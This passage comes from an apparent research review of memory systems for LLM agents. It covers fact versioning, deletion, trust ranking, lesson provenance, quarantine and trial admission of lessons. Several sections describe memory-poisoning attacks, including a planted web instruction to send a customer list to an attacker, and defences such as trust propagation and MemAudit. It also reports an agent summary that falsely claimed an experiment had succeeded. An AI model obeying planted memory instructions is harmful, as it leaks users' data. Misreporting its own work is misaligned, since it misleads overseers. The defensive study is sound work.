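| 9 | Migration log | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersede: version 14 ends and version 16 begins |
| 12 | User | "forget the database" | Delete: the program erases both versions and the dispute |

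Because the program closes old entries instead of overwriting them, it can answer questions about the past. For a question asked at time $t$ about an earlier time $t'$, it returns the entry that it had recorded by $t$ and for which

$$\text{start} \le t' < \text{end}$$

The system answers PostgreSQL 14 when asked on day 7. On day 10 it answers PostgreSQL 16, but still answers PostgreSQL 14 when asked about day 6. On day 13 it gives no value and explains that the user had the value deleted.

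The dates show when the agent heard about a change. If a user says on Friday, "we migrated last Tuesday", the new entry starts on Friday, so the agent gives the wrong answer to a question about Wednesday.

### How LEDGER deletes a fact

A deletion request can identify the events that stated a fact or only describe the fact. If it only describes the fact, a model matches the description to the known slots. The program then adds any slot that the description names outright, because the model sometimes misses one.

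For each affected slot, the program erases all past and present values, along with disputed and unconfirmed ones. It keeps a marker, called a tombstone, that records the deletion but not the deleted value. So a question about day 6 that the program could answer on day 10 gets no answer after day 12. If the user later names a database again, the program opens a new entry.

A second version, LEDGER+EP, also stores raw messages and other events, so that it can answer questions that the slots don't cover. Deletion then takes more work, because the value may survive in an old message. The program removes every message that

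- gave rise to an erased value;
- mentions an erased value;
- predates the request and names a deleted slot outright;
- comes from the agent, predates the request and names the thing that the request is about.

It also blocks these events, so replaying the history after a crash can't bring them back. The rules deliberately remove more than they need to, and Islam and colleagues didn't measure how much useful detail they remove.

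Deletion misses a user's message if the model never extracted the value from it and the message names neither the slot nor any erased value. The message then stays in the store, and the agent can still retrieve it. Deletion also doesn't remove the fact from earlier backups, cached responses or logs. Lessons and summaries written from a deleted fact are harder to handle, and LEDGER avoids the problem by not storing any.

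### What the tests showed

Islam and colleagues generated synthetic histories in which several users work on software services, facts change, documents become outdated, and users ask the agent to forget things. They developed the rules on one set of histories and tested the finished system once on a second set, with 526 questions. They also used 210 questions from LongMemEval, an existing benchmark on long chat histories. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, wrote the answers for every memory system.

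LEDGER+EP has two modes. In fallback mode, it searches the raw messages only when the slots have no answer. In augment mode, it always adds some messages. Full replay gives the model the entire history each time.

| Memory | Coding questions correct (%) | LongMemEval correct (%) | Tokens per LongMemEval question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 83.3 | 74.8 | 108,447 |
| Search over raw messages | 78.5 | 71.4 | 1,072 |
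| Mem0 | 66.2 | 71.0 | 221 |
| LEDGER, slots only | 88.2 | 41.0 | 15 |
| LEDGER+EP, fallback | 91.1 | 70.5 | 593 |
| LEDGER+EP, augment | 91.8 | 74.8 | 1,087 |

On the coding questions, fallback mode beat full replay by 7.8 points. Its lead had been 12.2 points on the histories used for development, so those results overstated its advantage, as Islam and colleagues point out.

On LongMemEval, augment mode matched full replay with 1% of the text, though the sample is small enough that either could actually be about six points better. The slots alone did badly because most of the questions are about a single detail in a long chat, and LEDGER never answers from what the assistant said.

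The two main results also come from different modes. On the 512 development questions, fallback mode gave the answering model an outdated or otherwise wrong value 16 times, compared with 193 times for augment mode and 249 for full replay. Augment mode therefore gives up much of the protection that the rules provide. It still got the answers right because the current fact came first and the model usually used it.

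Ranking sources helped most clearly on questions where a stale document or the agent's own guess contradicted the user. The slots-only version answered 62 of these 67 questions correctly, and full replay answered 31. Keeping old entries helped with questions about the past. LEDGER answered 69 of those 93 correctly, and Mem0, which overwrites old entries, answered 27.

When deletion requests only described the fact, neither version of LEDGER sent a deleted value to the answering model. With full replay, the model received a deleted value in 46 questions and repeated it in 4. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the test setup gave full replay no way to act on a description. Even when the model doesn't repeat a deleted value it received, the program has still sent that value to the provider.

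LEDGER's remaining errors came from the model rather than from the program misapplying a rule. Of the slots-only version's 47 failures on the development questions, 20 happened because the model didn't connect a question to the right slot, and 16 because it had missed the first mention of a fact.

### When the trust order is wrong

The coding test can't show whether the trust order is right, because Islam and colleagues built the same order into it. Contradictions came only from documents and the assistant, never from a mistaken user. The researchers acknowledge this and didn't test other rankings.

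Suppose that on day 1 the user says from memory that the service runs PostgreSQL 14, but it already runs version 16. On day 3 a colleague corrects the README. LEDGER files the correction as a dispute and keeps giving version 14 until a correction comes from a user, a tool result or a code change. The same happens if the user was right on day 1 but the service later migrated and only the README records the migration.

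Tools can cause the opposite error. If the migration log on day 9 came from a test server, it would still replace what the user said, because it has the same trust level and is newer.

Repetition can make a wrong entry harder to correct. Suppose a README introduces a value with trust 2, and the user reads it there and repeats it. This raises the entry to trust 3, and from then on an updated README can't change it. The user's message looks like a second source, although the user got the value from the README.

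Always preferring the newest source would fix the README cases but break the original example, where the README was out of date. *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark with its own memory for analysing public data, leaves unresolved conflicts visible to the model. That avoids hiding a correct document, but it relies on the model's judgment, and Qwen3-8B did far worse in *MemSyco-Bench* when it saw an old preference next to the new one. A person could review LEDGER's disputes instead, since the program keeps them with their sources.

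The trust order also makes LEDGER a poor fit for lessons. The agent's own model wrote the bakery lesson, so LEDGER would hold it as unconfirmed and never retrieve it. It would do the same to all 191 lessons that helped DeepSeek in IBM's tests. LEDGER could keep the two error messages as a fact, because a tool returned them, but not the rule about Fridays that the model inferred from them.

### A memory inherits the trust of its least trusted source

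A less drastic approach lets the agent keep its inferences but limits how it can use them. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) starts from an attack in which an agent reads a web page that says to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves a summary in its own words. Weeks later, when a user asks about backups, the program retrieves the note, in which the instruction now looks like the agent's own conclusion, and the agent sends the list.

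Under Louck's rule, a memory can never be more trusted than anything that went into it. If $S(m)$ is the set of sources for a memory $m$, including whoever wrote it, its trust is

$$T(m) = \min_{s \in S(m)} T(s)$$

The lowest level is for outside content such as web pages, the next is for the agent's own notes, and the highest is for the user and trusted tools. The program assigns the level based on the channel the text came through and ignores how the text describes itself. A summary of a web page therefore stays at the lowest level however the agent words it, and so does a trusted tool's output if the agent gave the tool text from that page.

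Before a consequential action, such as making a payment or sending out data, the program checks where the key value, such as the recipient's address, came from. If it came from an untrusted memory, the action needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that specific action. Copies of the same web page don't count as confirmation, however many there are, and two services that draw on the same underlying data count as one source.

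Louck tested this on eight models. Planted memories made undefended agents carry out the attacker's action 84% of the time, or 68% when rewriting or repetition had disguised the memories' origin. With the rule, both figures were zero. A defence that traced each memory back through recorded links stopped the direct attacks but let through 47% of the disguised ones, because a summary can break the link.

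The zeros are less surprising than they look because the program refuses any action that meets its definition of an attack. The tests mainly confirm that the code does what Louck designed it to do. He wrote most of the attack scenarios himself, though the rule also blocked his reproductions of four published attacks. The protection depends on correct labels, and if an attacker controls a trusted tool, the program will label its output as trusted.

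The rule blocks useful information along with attacks. Suppose the bakery changes its email address for orders and announces it on its website. The agent needs the new address, but the program won't let it send an order there without confirmation. In Louck's tests, agents completed 96% of legitimate tasks with the full system, but only 77% when he removed the way for trusted sources to confirm outside claims. His scenarios supplied those sources, and nobody has measured how often two independent ones exist in ordinary work. Where they don't, the user has to approve the action.

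Merging lessons spreads the restriction. If one lesson in ten draws on an outside page, and a program merges $n$ lessons at random, the chance that the merged lesson contains no outside material is $0.9^n$. That is 73% for three lessons, about the average for IBM's merged lessons, and 35% for ten. An office assistant reads websites in almost every run, so nearly all its lessons could end up at the lowest level. Its users would then have to approve almost everything, and may stop reading what they approve.

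The rule also doesn't protect against honest mistakes. An untrusted memory can still influence what the agent says, and a user who believes the bakery lesson will approve the café's payment every Friday.

### A correct record of a false claim

Even a complete source record shows only where a claim came from. Joshi (2026) makes this point in *Eywa*, his paper on the memory system of the same name: "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth." Eywa saves the original messages before a model extracts anything from them, and links each extracted fact to the messages that support it. If a user says something false or sarcastic, Eywa can show who said it and when, but the stored fact may match the message and still be wrong.

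The links do allow a more precise diagnosis. Joshi distinguishes three cases: the stored fact isn't supported by its source, the program uses an outdated fact or one about the wrong person, and the right fact never reaches the model. Someone with the original messages and a log of what the program retrieved can tell these apart. None of them covers a fact that was stored accurately but was already wrong in the source.

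Lessons add a further difficulty because usually no source states them. Every field in the bakery's record is accurate, but the lesson may still be wrong. To find out whether the bakery takes orders on other Fridays, someone has to search the run again for another explanation or call the bakery.

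## Checking a lesson against the run it came from

An agent can search the run a lesson came from if the program has kept that run and linked the lesson to it. Fang and colleagues had already said that every lesson needs a link to its source trajectory and the outcome. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built WikiTrace, a memory system that gives the agent these links and prompts it to use them. WikiTrace keeps its lessons alongside the trajectories, unlike Anti-Persistence, which discards them. It also lets the agent's model decide which facts to believe, while LEDGER uses fixed rules.

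### Lessons, diagnoses and trajectories

WikiTrace builds its memory from a fixed set of practice runs. For each run, a model reads the task $x_i$, the trajectory $r_i$ and the outcome $s_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), and writes a diagnosis $c_i$ and a set of lessons $I_i$:

$$(c_i, I_i) = \text{Compiler}(x_i, r_i, s_i)$$

The diagnosis of a successful run lists the decisions that seem to have mattered, and the diagnosis of a failed run lists likely causes, each with a supporting observation. Both are guesses, because the model is told only whether the run succeeded. The model writes at most three lessons per run. Each lesson is a separate file with a piece of advice, the conditions for using it, and links to the diagnosis and the unaltered trajectory. The program never merges, edits or deletes lessons, so each one comes from exactly one run.

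When a new task begins, the agent receives all the lessons at once, along with a list of the three past runs whose tasks are most similar. The diagnoses and trajectories are in a read-only folder, which the agent can search without using up any of the steps the task allows. The prompt asks it to open a lesson's source when

- the lesson gives the right kind of action but not enough detail to carry it out;
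- the lesson came from a failed run;
- two lessons disagree;
- an action fails.

The prompt also warns that diagnoses of failed runs are often wrong and that only the recorded turns are certain. The agent must not replay an old run, because that run started from a different state. It may take from the old run only facts it can check against the current task, such as the format of a command.

### The lamp rule

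One household chore in ALFWorld is to look at a vase under a desk lamp. The agent must hold the vase while the lamp is on. Lee and colleagues' agent did this reliably without memory, but failed when it had a list of rules written by ExpeL. According to one rule, the task ends once the lamp is on and the object is at the lamp's location, "either on the surface or in your hand". The agent turned on the lamp, left the vase beside it on the desk and declared the task done.

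One of the runs the rule came from contradicts it. In that run the agent had to look at a pencil. The lamp was on from turn 4 and the pencil lay beside it on the desk, but the task ended only at turn 8, when the agent picked the pencil up. ExpeL had this run as input when it added the words about the surface, but the agent that later followed the rule had no way to look up the run.

An agent with WikiTrace corrected a wrong lesson in PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. A lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent that had the same lessons without their sources followed the wrong one and failed.

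### What went wrong in 355 failures

To find out how often stored items cause such failures, Lee and colleagues collected 355 runs in which the agent failed with memory on a task it had solved in all three attempts without it. The runs came from five memory systems, including AWM, which turns successful runs into reusable workflows, and one that gives the agent WikiTrace's lessons without the sources. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task without memory, found the turn where the two diverged, and classified the cause.

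| Cause | All | ExpeL | ReasoningBank | AWM | Lessons alone | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | 70 | 31 | 15 | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| Sound item used outside its scope | 41 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Sound item misused | 45 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| Sound item followed, better one missed | 28 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 52 | 41 | 36 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 355 | 101 | 78 | 68 | 62 | 46 |

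In 184 cases, or 52%, the model traced the failure to a stored item that the agent had followed. In one out-of-scope case, a contact had asked the agent to order something and request the money for it. The agent did both, then sent a text message nobody had asked for, because a stored item recommended replying to requests for information. The evaluator failed the run for the extra message. In a case of misuse, a customer-service agent had a correct note that a customer can change the items in a pending order only once. The agent concluded from this that an address could be changed repeatedly, and it failed the task by changing the address a second time.

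In one case, an agent missed a better item in its memory and had trouble with the same AppWorld setting as IBM's agent. Its memory included a sound rule about reading every page of a list and requesting 20 entries at a time. The agent instead followed a rule about how to search for contacts and made one request at the default page size of 5, so it never saw the last of the six friends it had to add.

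Opening the original run could reveal that a lesson is wrong or was used outside its scope. These two causes account for 26 failures with lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace. Failures from misuse rose from 2 to 6, although these numbers are too small to mean much.

The classifying model could attribute a failure to a stored item only if the agent's reasoning referred to the item or its actions followed it, so an influence that the agent never mentioned could be classified as no link. An agent may also cite a lesson as the reason for something it would have done anyway. Some of the 355 failures are probably due to chance, because an agent that solves a task three times in a row can still fail the fourth time.

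### Gain, regression and the rerun

An average score can rise while memory breaks tasks that used to work. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the two effects separately. They ran the agent three times on each task without memory and set $B_i = 1$ if it solved task $i$ at least twice, and $B_i = 0$ otherwise. With $M_{i,t}$ as the outcome of trial $t$ with memory, they defined

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 1 \mid B_i = 0)$$

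$$\text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

Gain is the success rate on tasks that the agent usually fails without memory. Regression is the failure rate on tasks that it usually solves. The tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on five benchmarks, divided into eight sets of tasks.

| Setting | Average score | Regression (%) | Gain above a rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7 (rerun) | 0 |
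| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5 | 27 |
| Lessons with linked sources | 90.2 | 4.5 | 35 |

The 9.7% comes from running the agent three more times without memory and scoring those runs as if they had used it. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time. It will succeed in at least two of three attempts about 90% of the time, so the task will usually count as solved. The agent still has a 20% chance of failing on the next attempt, and that failure will count as a regression even though the agent used no memory.

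The lessons prevented more failures on these tasks than they caused, since the failure rate was 6.5% with lessons alone and 9.7% in the rerun. Without the rerun, the 6.5% would look like harm done by memory. Adding the sources lowered the rate further, to 4.5%. They may have helped to prevent some chance failures as well as undoing damage from bad lessons.

The absolute differences are modest. The paper's counts add up to 649 tasks that the agent usually solved without memory. In an average trial, it failed 39 of them with lessons alone and 26 with lessons and their sources. Of the 172 tasks it usually failed, it solved 98 with lessons alone and about 113 with both.

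The sources raised the score on all eight sets of tasks, by 1.2 to 8.3 points. The largest increase was on crafting unfamiliar items, where results also varied most between trials. With a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the sources raised the average on three sets from 90.9 to 92.7.

The three older systems averaged between 80.3 and 81.7, but every system had to learn from the same single pass through the practice runs. ExpeL therefore could not retry tasks or retrieve the trajectories that had helped it most on household chores.

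### What the comparison isolates

Lee and colleagues credit the 3.2-point advantage over lessons alone to both the sources and the prompt to open them. They credit the higher gain and lower regression only to access to the sources, although the agents' prompts also differed. Only the WikiTrace prompt included an instruction to check the lessons and a warning that accounts of failed runs are often wrong. It also listed, next to each lesson, which run it came from and whether that run had succeeded. In the AppWorld and customer-service tests, the WikiTrace agent had extra instructions to check the sources before starting.

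The warnings and labels alone might make an agent more careful, and there is some evidence that they did. In the three benchmarks set in simulated text worlds, WikiTrace runs that opened no source still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the matching runs with lessons alone, and the agent reported using 19–28% fewer lessons. Testing a version with the warnings and labels but no files would separate their effect from that of the sources. The main comparison includes no such version, so the improvements in score, gain and regression reflect the combined effect of the sources, the labels and the prompt.

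### When agents open the sources

In the text worlds, the agent opened a source in 430 of roughly 1,600 runs (27%). It did so more often on hard tasks (44% of runs) than on easy ones (22%). The improvement over using lessons alone was also larger in runs where the agent opened a source than in runs where it didn't, and this difference was greater on hard tasks (4.1 points) than on easy ones (1.8 points). But the agent chose when to open a source, so the two kinds of run may differ in other ways.

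Language models also classified why the agent looked at past runs. The most common reason, at 38%, was a routine check before anything had gone wrong, and in those cases the lead over lessons alone was only 3.4 points. The lead was 10.4 points when the agent looked because it was blocked or doubted a lesson. It was largest, at 17.3 points, when a blocked agent searched for a specific fact. Some of the benefit therefore comes from looking up facts in old runs rather than from catching bad lessons.

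Doubt about a lesson prompted only about 8% of the searches. The agent revised a lesson in 24% of the runs that opened a source, or about 6% of all runs in the text worlds. These revision rates are uncertain because the classifying models often disagreed about what effect a source had.

The conditions for opening a source also miss errors that don't make an action fail. IBM's pagination lesson, for example, made the agent stop reading too early. If that lesson had come from a successful run and nothing in the store contradicted it, WikiTrace's agent would have had little reason to open its source.

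Other agents make poor use of evidence they already have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues (a different group from the earlier Wangs) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a model controlling a robot could consult visual replays of its earlier attempts but rarely did.

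### What a source can't settle

A link to the original run lets the agent check a lesson, but doesn't guarantee that the lesson is correct. The agent could refute the lamp rule using the pencil run because that run happened to include the situation the rule got wrong. The bakery run contains only one Friday, so the agent could at most learn from it that the lesson is a guess worth testing.

An outdated lesson is even harder to catch, because it matches the run it came from. If the bakery refused Friday orders in April and began taking them in June, a careful check of the April run would only make the agent more confident in the old lesson. The diagnosis can also mislead, because the same model wrote it from the same limited information as the lesson.

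WikiTrace's agent also can't save what it learns from a check. The memory is read-only, so an agent that finds a wrong lesson corrects it only for the current task. The next agent receives the same lesson and has to find the error again.

Putting every lesson in the prompt becomes harder as the memory grows. In the ALFWorld example, 50 practice runs produced 141 lessons. At that rate, a thousand runs would produce about 2,800. IBM's weaker model already did worse with 199 lessons than with a selection of about 29. Lee and colleagues leave open how to select lessons. Selection would also weaken one of the safeguards, because an agent can notice that two lessons disagree only if the program retrieves both.

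Reading the trajectories along with the lessons costs only 1.17 times as much per task as using the lessons alone. Storing the trajectories also means storing the private details in them.

*MUSE* (2026), a memory system for agents that write scientific code, supplies each retrieved lesson with the original code and its test results, which the agent can inspect. Before any new task begins, a reviewing model also compares the lessons meant for all tasks with their sources and corrects them. Each correction benefits every later task, but the reviewer has to judge a lesson without knowing what tasks the agent will use it for.

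### Evidence from other studies

No independent group appears to have repeated the WikiTrace experiments. Related studies support keeping the trajectories, with some reservations. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping raw records and rewriting them as lessons, the agents mostly kept the records and were about twice as accurate as agents forced to rewrite. On WebShop, AWM's success rate fell from 64% with 8 examples to 20% with 128, no better than having no memory, while raw trajectories showed no such drop.

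Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use the stored material they are given. They scrambled, emptied or replaced that material in four memory systems and measured performance. Damaging the trajectories usually made agents much worse, but damaging the lessons often made little difference. With ReasoningBank, which supplies only lessons, removing them lowered the success rate, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols barely did.

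That result is hard to reconcile with the 184 failures in which an agent apparently followed a stored item. Both could be true if lessons have little effect on most tasks but a large effect on a few, which an average would hide. The result also raises the possibility that part of the 7.5-point benefit from WikiTrace's lessons alone has little to do with their content.

Agents can also rely too much on trajectories. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) points out that a trajectory gives an agent both a useful procedure and details that no longer apply. Agents in that study did better, and used 48.9% fewer tokens, with an account of the old run written for the current task than with the full trajectory. WikiTrace relies on its prompt to stop agents from replaying old runs.

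### Whether sources help people find errors

A person reviewing a memory store could follow the same links. None of the following studies measured whether doing so helps people find wrong lessons faster, and most are about other kinds of AI output.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit text written by a language model. One interface showed them which claims the source papers supported and what the text had left out, while the other gave only ordinary citations. The detailed links lowered their trust in the model. But checking took effort and they had limited time, and they didn't edit the text any more heavily.

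People may not open the links. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which sources made people more confident in an answer, although people often didn't check sources they had to click to open. Showing the evidence closer to the claim seems to help. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated the usefulness of passages offered to support a model's answers. When the passages were missing or inadequate, they often searched by keyword instead.

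*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the problem of reviewing an agent's memory. Fourteen researchers reviewed long agent runs with two interfaces. Both provided the full transcript, but the Atlas interface also showed the agent's decisions as a tree, with links to the papers and experiments each decision produced. Thirteen of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas, and all 14 preferred it for understanding what the agent had decided and why. The researchers had the same time limit with each interface, and the study didn't count the errors they found.

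Six of them then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One researcher understood from the agent's summary that an experiment had run successfully, but then checked the trajectory and found that the agent had never managed to retrieve the intended dataset.

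## Quarantining and testing doubtful lessons

Checking a lesson against its source often doesn't settle whether it is true, as with the bakery lesson. If the program deletes the lesson, the agent loses a rule that may be true, but if it does nothing, the office may go on paying café prices. Quarantine is a compromise, because people can still examine the lesson and try it in test runs while the agent does its ordinary work without it.

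### Four states

| State | Who can use the lesson | What should move it there |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Test runs only | A model writes it after a run |
| Active | Any task that retrieves it | It helps on tasks other than its own and does no harm on tasks the agent already solves |
| Quarantined | Test runs and reviewers | Someone traces a failure to it, or it conflicts with its source or with another lesson |
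| Retired | Nobody, though the program keeps it and the reason | A test refutes it, or conditions have changed |

The names of these states vary between systems. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls them provisional, active, summary and archived. Only active lessons and some summaries can reach the agent during an ordinary task. LEDGER's held and disputed values work similarly for facts.

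Retiring a lesson, unlike deleting it, can be undone. A lesson about a shop's summer hours, for example, is wrong in November but right again in June. The memory system in *MEMOIR* (2026) retires outdated facts reversibly.

Releasing a lesson from quarantine is harder than putting it there, because no agent acts on a quarantined lesson, so ordinary work produces no evidence for or against it. The lesson stays there unless someone schedules a test. The same problem applies to new lessons. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a probation period for them, but leaves open how long it should last, what the criteria for passing should be, and what happens when the probation area fills up.

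### What quarantine has to block

To quarantine a lesson, the program first has to block every route by which it could reach the agent. IBM's library adds its high-support lessons to every task without searching for them, so a filter on search results would miss a quarantined lesson among them. Leaving the lesson in use with a warning label is a poor substitute, because agents in Kwon's tests often acted on memories tagged "unverified".

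The program also has to keep the lesson out of merges. If a model combines the bakery lesson with two sound ones about lunch orders, the merged lesson has a new identifier, a higher support count and no quarantine label. The program should also keep the doubtful lesson out of the input of any model that writes new lessons. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with an agent that kept writing new skills from its own runs. When the experimenters removed the harmful skills it had started from, the agent recovered little of its lost performance. It recovered more, but not all, when they also removed every skill descended from those. The experimenters knew exactly which skills were descended from the harmful ones, but few real systems have that information.

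Sharing is the third thing to block, because a second agent that has copied a lesson keeps its copy when the first store quarantines the original. One system in the survey, Zep Agent Skills, links each skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system removes the skill from search until it is repaired. A skill sent to another group's store must also pass that store's admission check. The runs show why the first agent learned the skill, but the second group still has to decide whether its own users may use it.

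### Trying a lesson out first

*Hippo* (2026) describes an experiment that produced a bad lesson, which a short trial would have caught. The task was to list the code repositories that a user had contributed to and that had more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. No repositories qualified, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, where such repositories did exist, the agent retrieved this harmless-looking lesson, answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each.

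A later version of the system wrote a lesson about sorting the repositories by stars and checking the counts, and the agent then succeeded in every attempt. The developers had changed two things between the versions, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Still, a trial on any one of the three tasks would have revealed the flaw in the first lesson.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, make such a trial the condition for admission. A model first restates the lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and how a program can check that result. The program then runs the agent with and without the lesson on three sets of tasks:

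- 8 tasks on which the lesson should help;
- 16 tasks meant to expose a lesson that is too broad, such as ones that look similar but need a different approach;
- 16 tasks that the agent already solves.

If $J(x)$ is the agent's average score on task $x$ without the lesson and $J_h(x)$ is its score with lesson $h$, the effect of the lesson is

$$\Delta_h(x) = J_h(x) - J(x)$$

The program admits the lesson if the average effect on the first set is at least 0.03, no more than 5% of tasks in the second set have a lower score or lack the expected result, and the average loss on the third set is at most 0.01. When a lesson helps but fails on tasks that a narrower condition would exclude, the program narrows the condition once and repeats the tests.

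In one run, the program admitted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on the first set, and these went wrong on 23% of the second set on average. A program that tested only whether a lesson helps on similar tasks would have stored them all. When the team left out the second set, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and the agent's average on AppWorld fell from 78.8% to 75.8%. When the team replaced the trial with a language model's judgment, the average fell further, to 74.1%.

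The test sets are very small, however. With one run on each of 16 tasks, a single failure is a 6.25% failure rate, which is enough to reject a lesson. Even so, a lesson that does harm on 10% of such tasks has a 19% chance of passing ($0.9^{16}$). A harmless lesson can also fail by chance. When Lee and colleagues' agent was rerun without any memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. At that rate, an agent with a harmless lesson would get through 16 previously solved tasks without a failure only about 20% of the time. Tang and colleagues reduce this noise by using three random seeds where results vary and, where they can, the same seeds with and without the lesson, though fixing the seed did not remove the noise in IBM's tests.

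The paper also proves that lessons admitted by a stricter gate than the one in its method will be reliable on tasks beyond the ones tested. The stricter gate uses confidence bounds instead of the observed rates. With 16 tasks, no lesson could pass it at the 95% level, because even a perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of 17%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes at least 59 tasks without a failure.

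### Cheaper checks

Running 40 tasks twice for every proposed lesson takes a lot of computation, so other systems use evidence they already have. *Engram* (2026) describes a memory for agents that tune machine-learning models. Each lesson names a setting, a range of starting values and a change to make. The program publishes a lesson only if the lesson predicts past results better than the default guide, including in tests that preserve the order of events. The lesson must also draw on at least five different models and pass two separate language-model reviews.

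This needs no new runs, but it depends on a long record of similar trials with numerical results. The five-model rule would also work badly elsewhere, since a similar rule would have excluded the rare lessons that seem to account for most of IBM's gain.

Another option is to test a hint's effect on a single decision. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible action with and without the proposed hint, keeping the rest of the input the same. A hint from a success must make the action that worked more likely, while a hint from a failure must make the failed action less likely or change the model's first choice. This shows that the hint affects the decision, but not that it improves it. For example, the bakery lesson would pass easily because it reliably sends the agent to the café.

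The lesson from the bakery run might also survive a careful reading. The reviewing model in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) accepts a lesson only if the trajectories support it, it is specific, it would change what the agent does, and it doesn't repeat a lesson already chosen. The model is instructed to accept nothing rather than something mediocre. The bakery lesson could still pass because the run does contain two error messages, and the lesson is specific, useful if true, and not a repeat.

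MemGuard scores the run that a lesson came from. A model rates the run from 1 to 5 on four points: whether the agent finished the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the approach would generalise. The program converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1, and a lesson becomes active only if the score is at least 0.70 and the confidence is at least 0.60. If the score is borderline or the ratings disagree, the model reads the run twice more, once looking at the evidence and once at the risks.

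Wang and colleagues compared about 52,000 of these judgments with the true outcomes and found that the model had accepted 9.3% of the failed runs as successes. They also traced 60 wrong acceptances through the system. Later checks stopped 38 of them before a lesson became active but did not stop the other 22.

### Judging a lesson by what happens next

Using an active lesson provides more evidence about it. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), counters track how often agents used each lesson and how often success or failure followed. Lessons that keep preceding failures drop in the ranking, and the program may eventually remove them. The agent receives five lessons per task, so it is as hard to tell which ones affected the outcome as it was with the hospital agent that Xiong and colleagues studied.

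Judging a record after only a few uses also causes mistakes. Once about five tasks had used a record, the hospital agent's program deleted it if those tasks' average score was 0.7 or less. Suppose a record does no harm and the tasks that use it succeed 80% of the time. If the program first applies the rule after five uses, it has a 26% chance of deleting the record at that point.

A fairer method is to withhold the lesson at random and compare the two groups of runs. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time without the lesson and 70% of the time with it. The number of independent runs needed in each group is

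$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the fall, at 80%. The two groups together need about 580 runs, which would take an office assistant that orders lunch every Friday more than 11 years.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 runs per group, while detecting a fall to 40% takes only about 20. Counting outcomes can therefore catch disastrous lessons fairly quickly if agents use them often, but it works poorly for lessons that are rarely used and do moderate harm. Testing all 191 of IBM's lessons for a 10-point fall would take more than 55,000 runs, even if they shared one comparison group. At the 5% significance level, about ten of them would appear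 to make a difference even if none did.

Testing whether a lesson is true can take far less work than measuring its effect on success. The bakery lesson is that the bakery refuses orders every Friday, so one accepted order on an ordinary Friday refutes it. IBM's team likewise understood its pagination lesson by following the steps that made the agent stop early. This kind of test doesn't work for vague lessons such as "check the details carefully", which no single run could refute.

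### Ranking suspects after a failure

Outsiders can plant false lessons in an agent's memory, and people may not notice until the agent does something harmful. They must then decide which of perhaps hundreds of entries to quarantine. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ranks the entries by combining two scores.

The first comes from replaying the failure. The program removes one entry $m$ that the agent had retrieved, runs the same request again and compares the results. If $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, $y$ is the original output and $y_{-m}$ is the output without the entry, the causal score is

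$$C(m) = h(y) - h(y_{-m})$$

An entry scores 1 if the harm disappears without it. The program adds up these scores over all the recorded failures.

The second score looks for entries that don't fit the rest of the store. A small language model estimates how strongly each pair of entries conflicts, and the program adds up an entry's conflicts $w$ with its neighbours, weighted by how similar the two entries are:

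$$S(m) = \sum_{m'} w(m, m')\,\text{sim}(m, m')$$

After putting both scores on a common scale, the program ranks the entries by $0.6\,C(m) + 0.4\,S(m)$ and removes those at the top.

The tests used a question-answering agent and a shopping agent whose stores contained planted entries. The percentages measure how often GPT-4o still did what the attacker wanted. Random removal took out as many entries as the full method.

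| Agent | Before | Random removal | Causal score only | Conflict score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 70.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Shopping | 83.3 | 87.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 |

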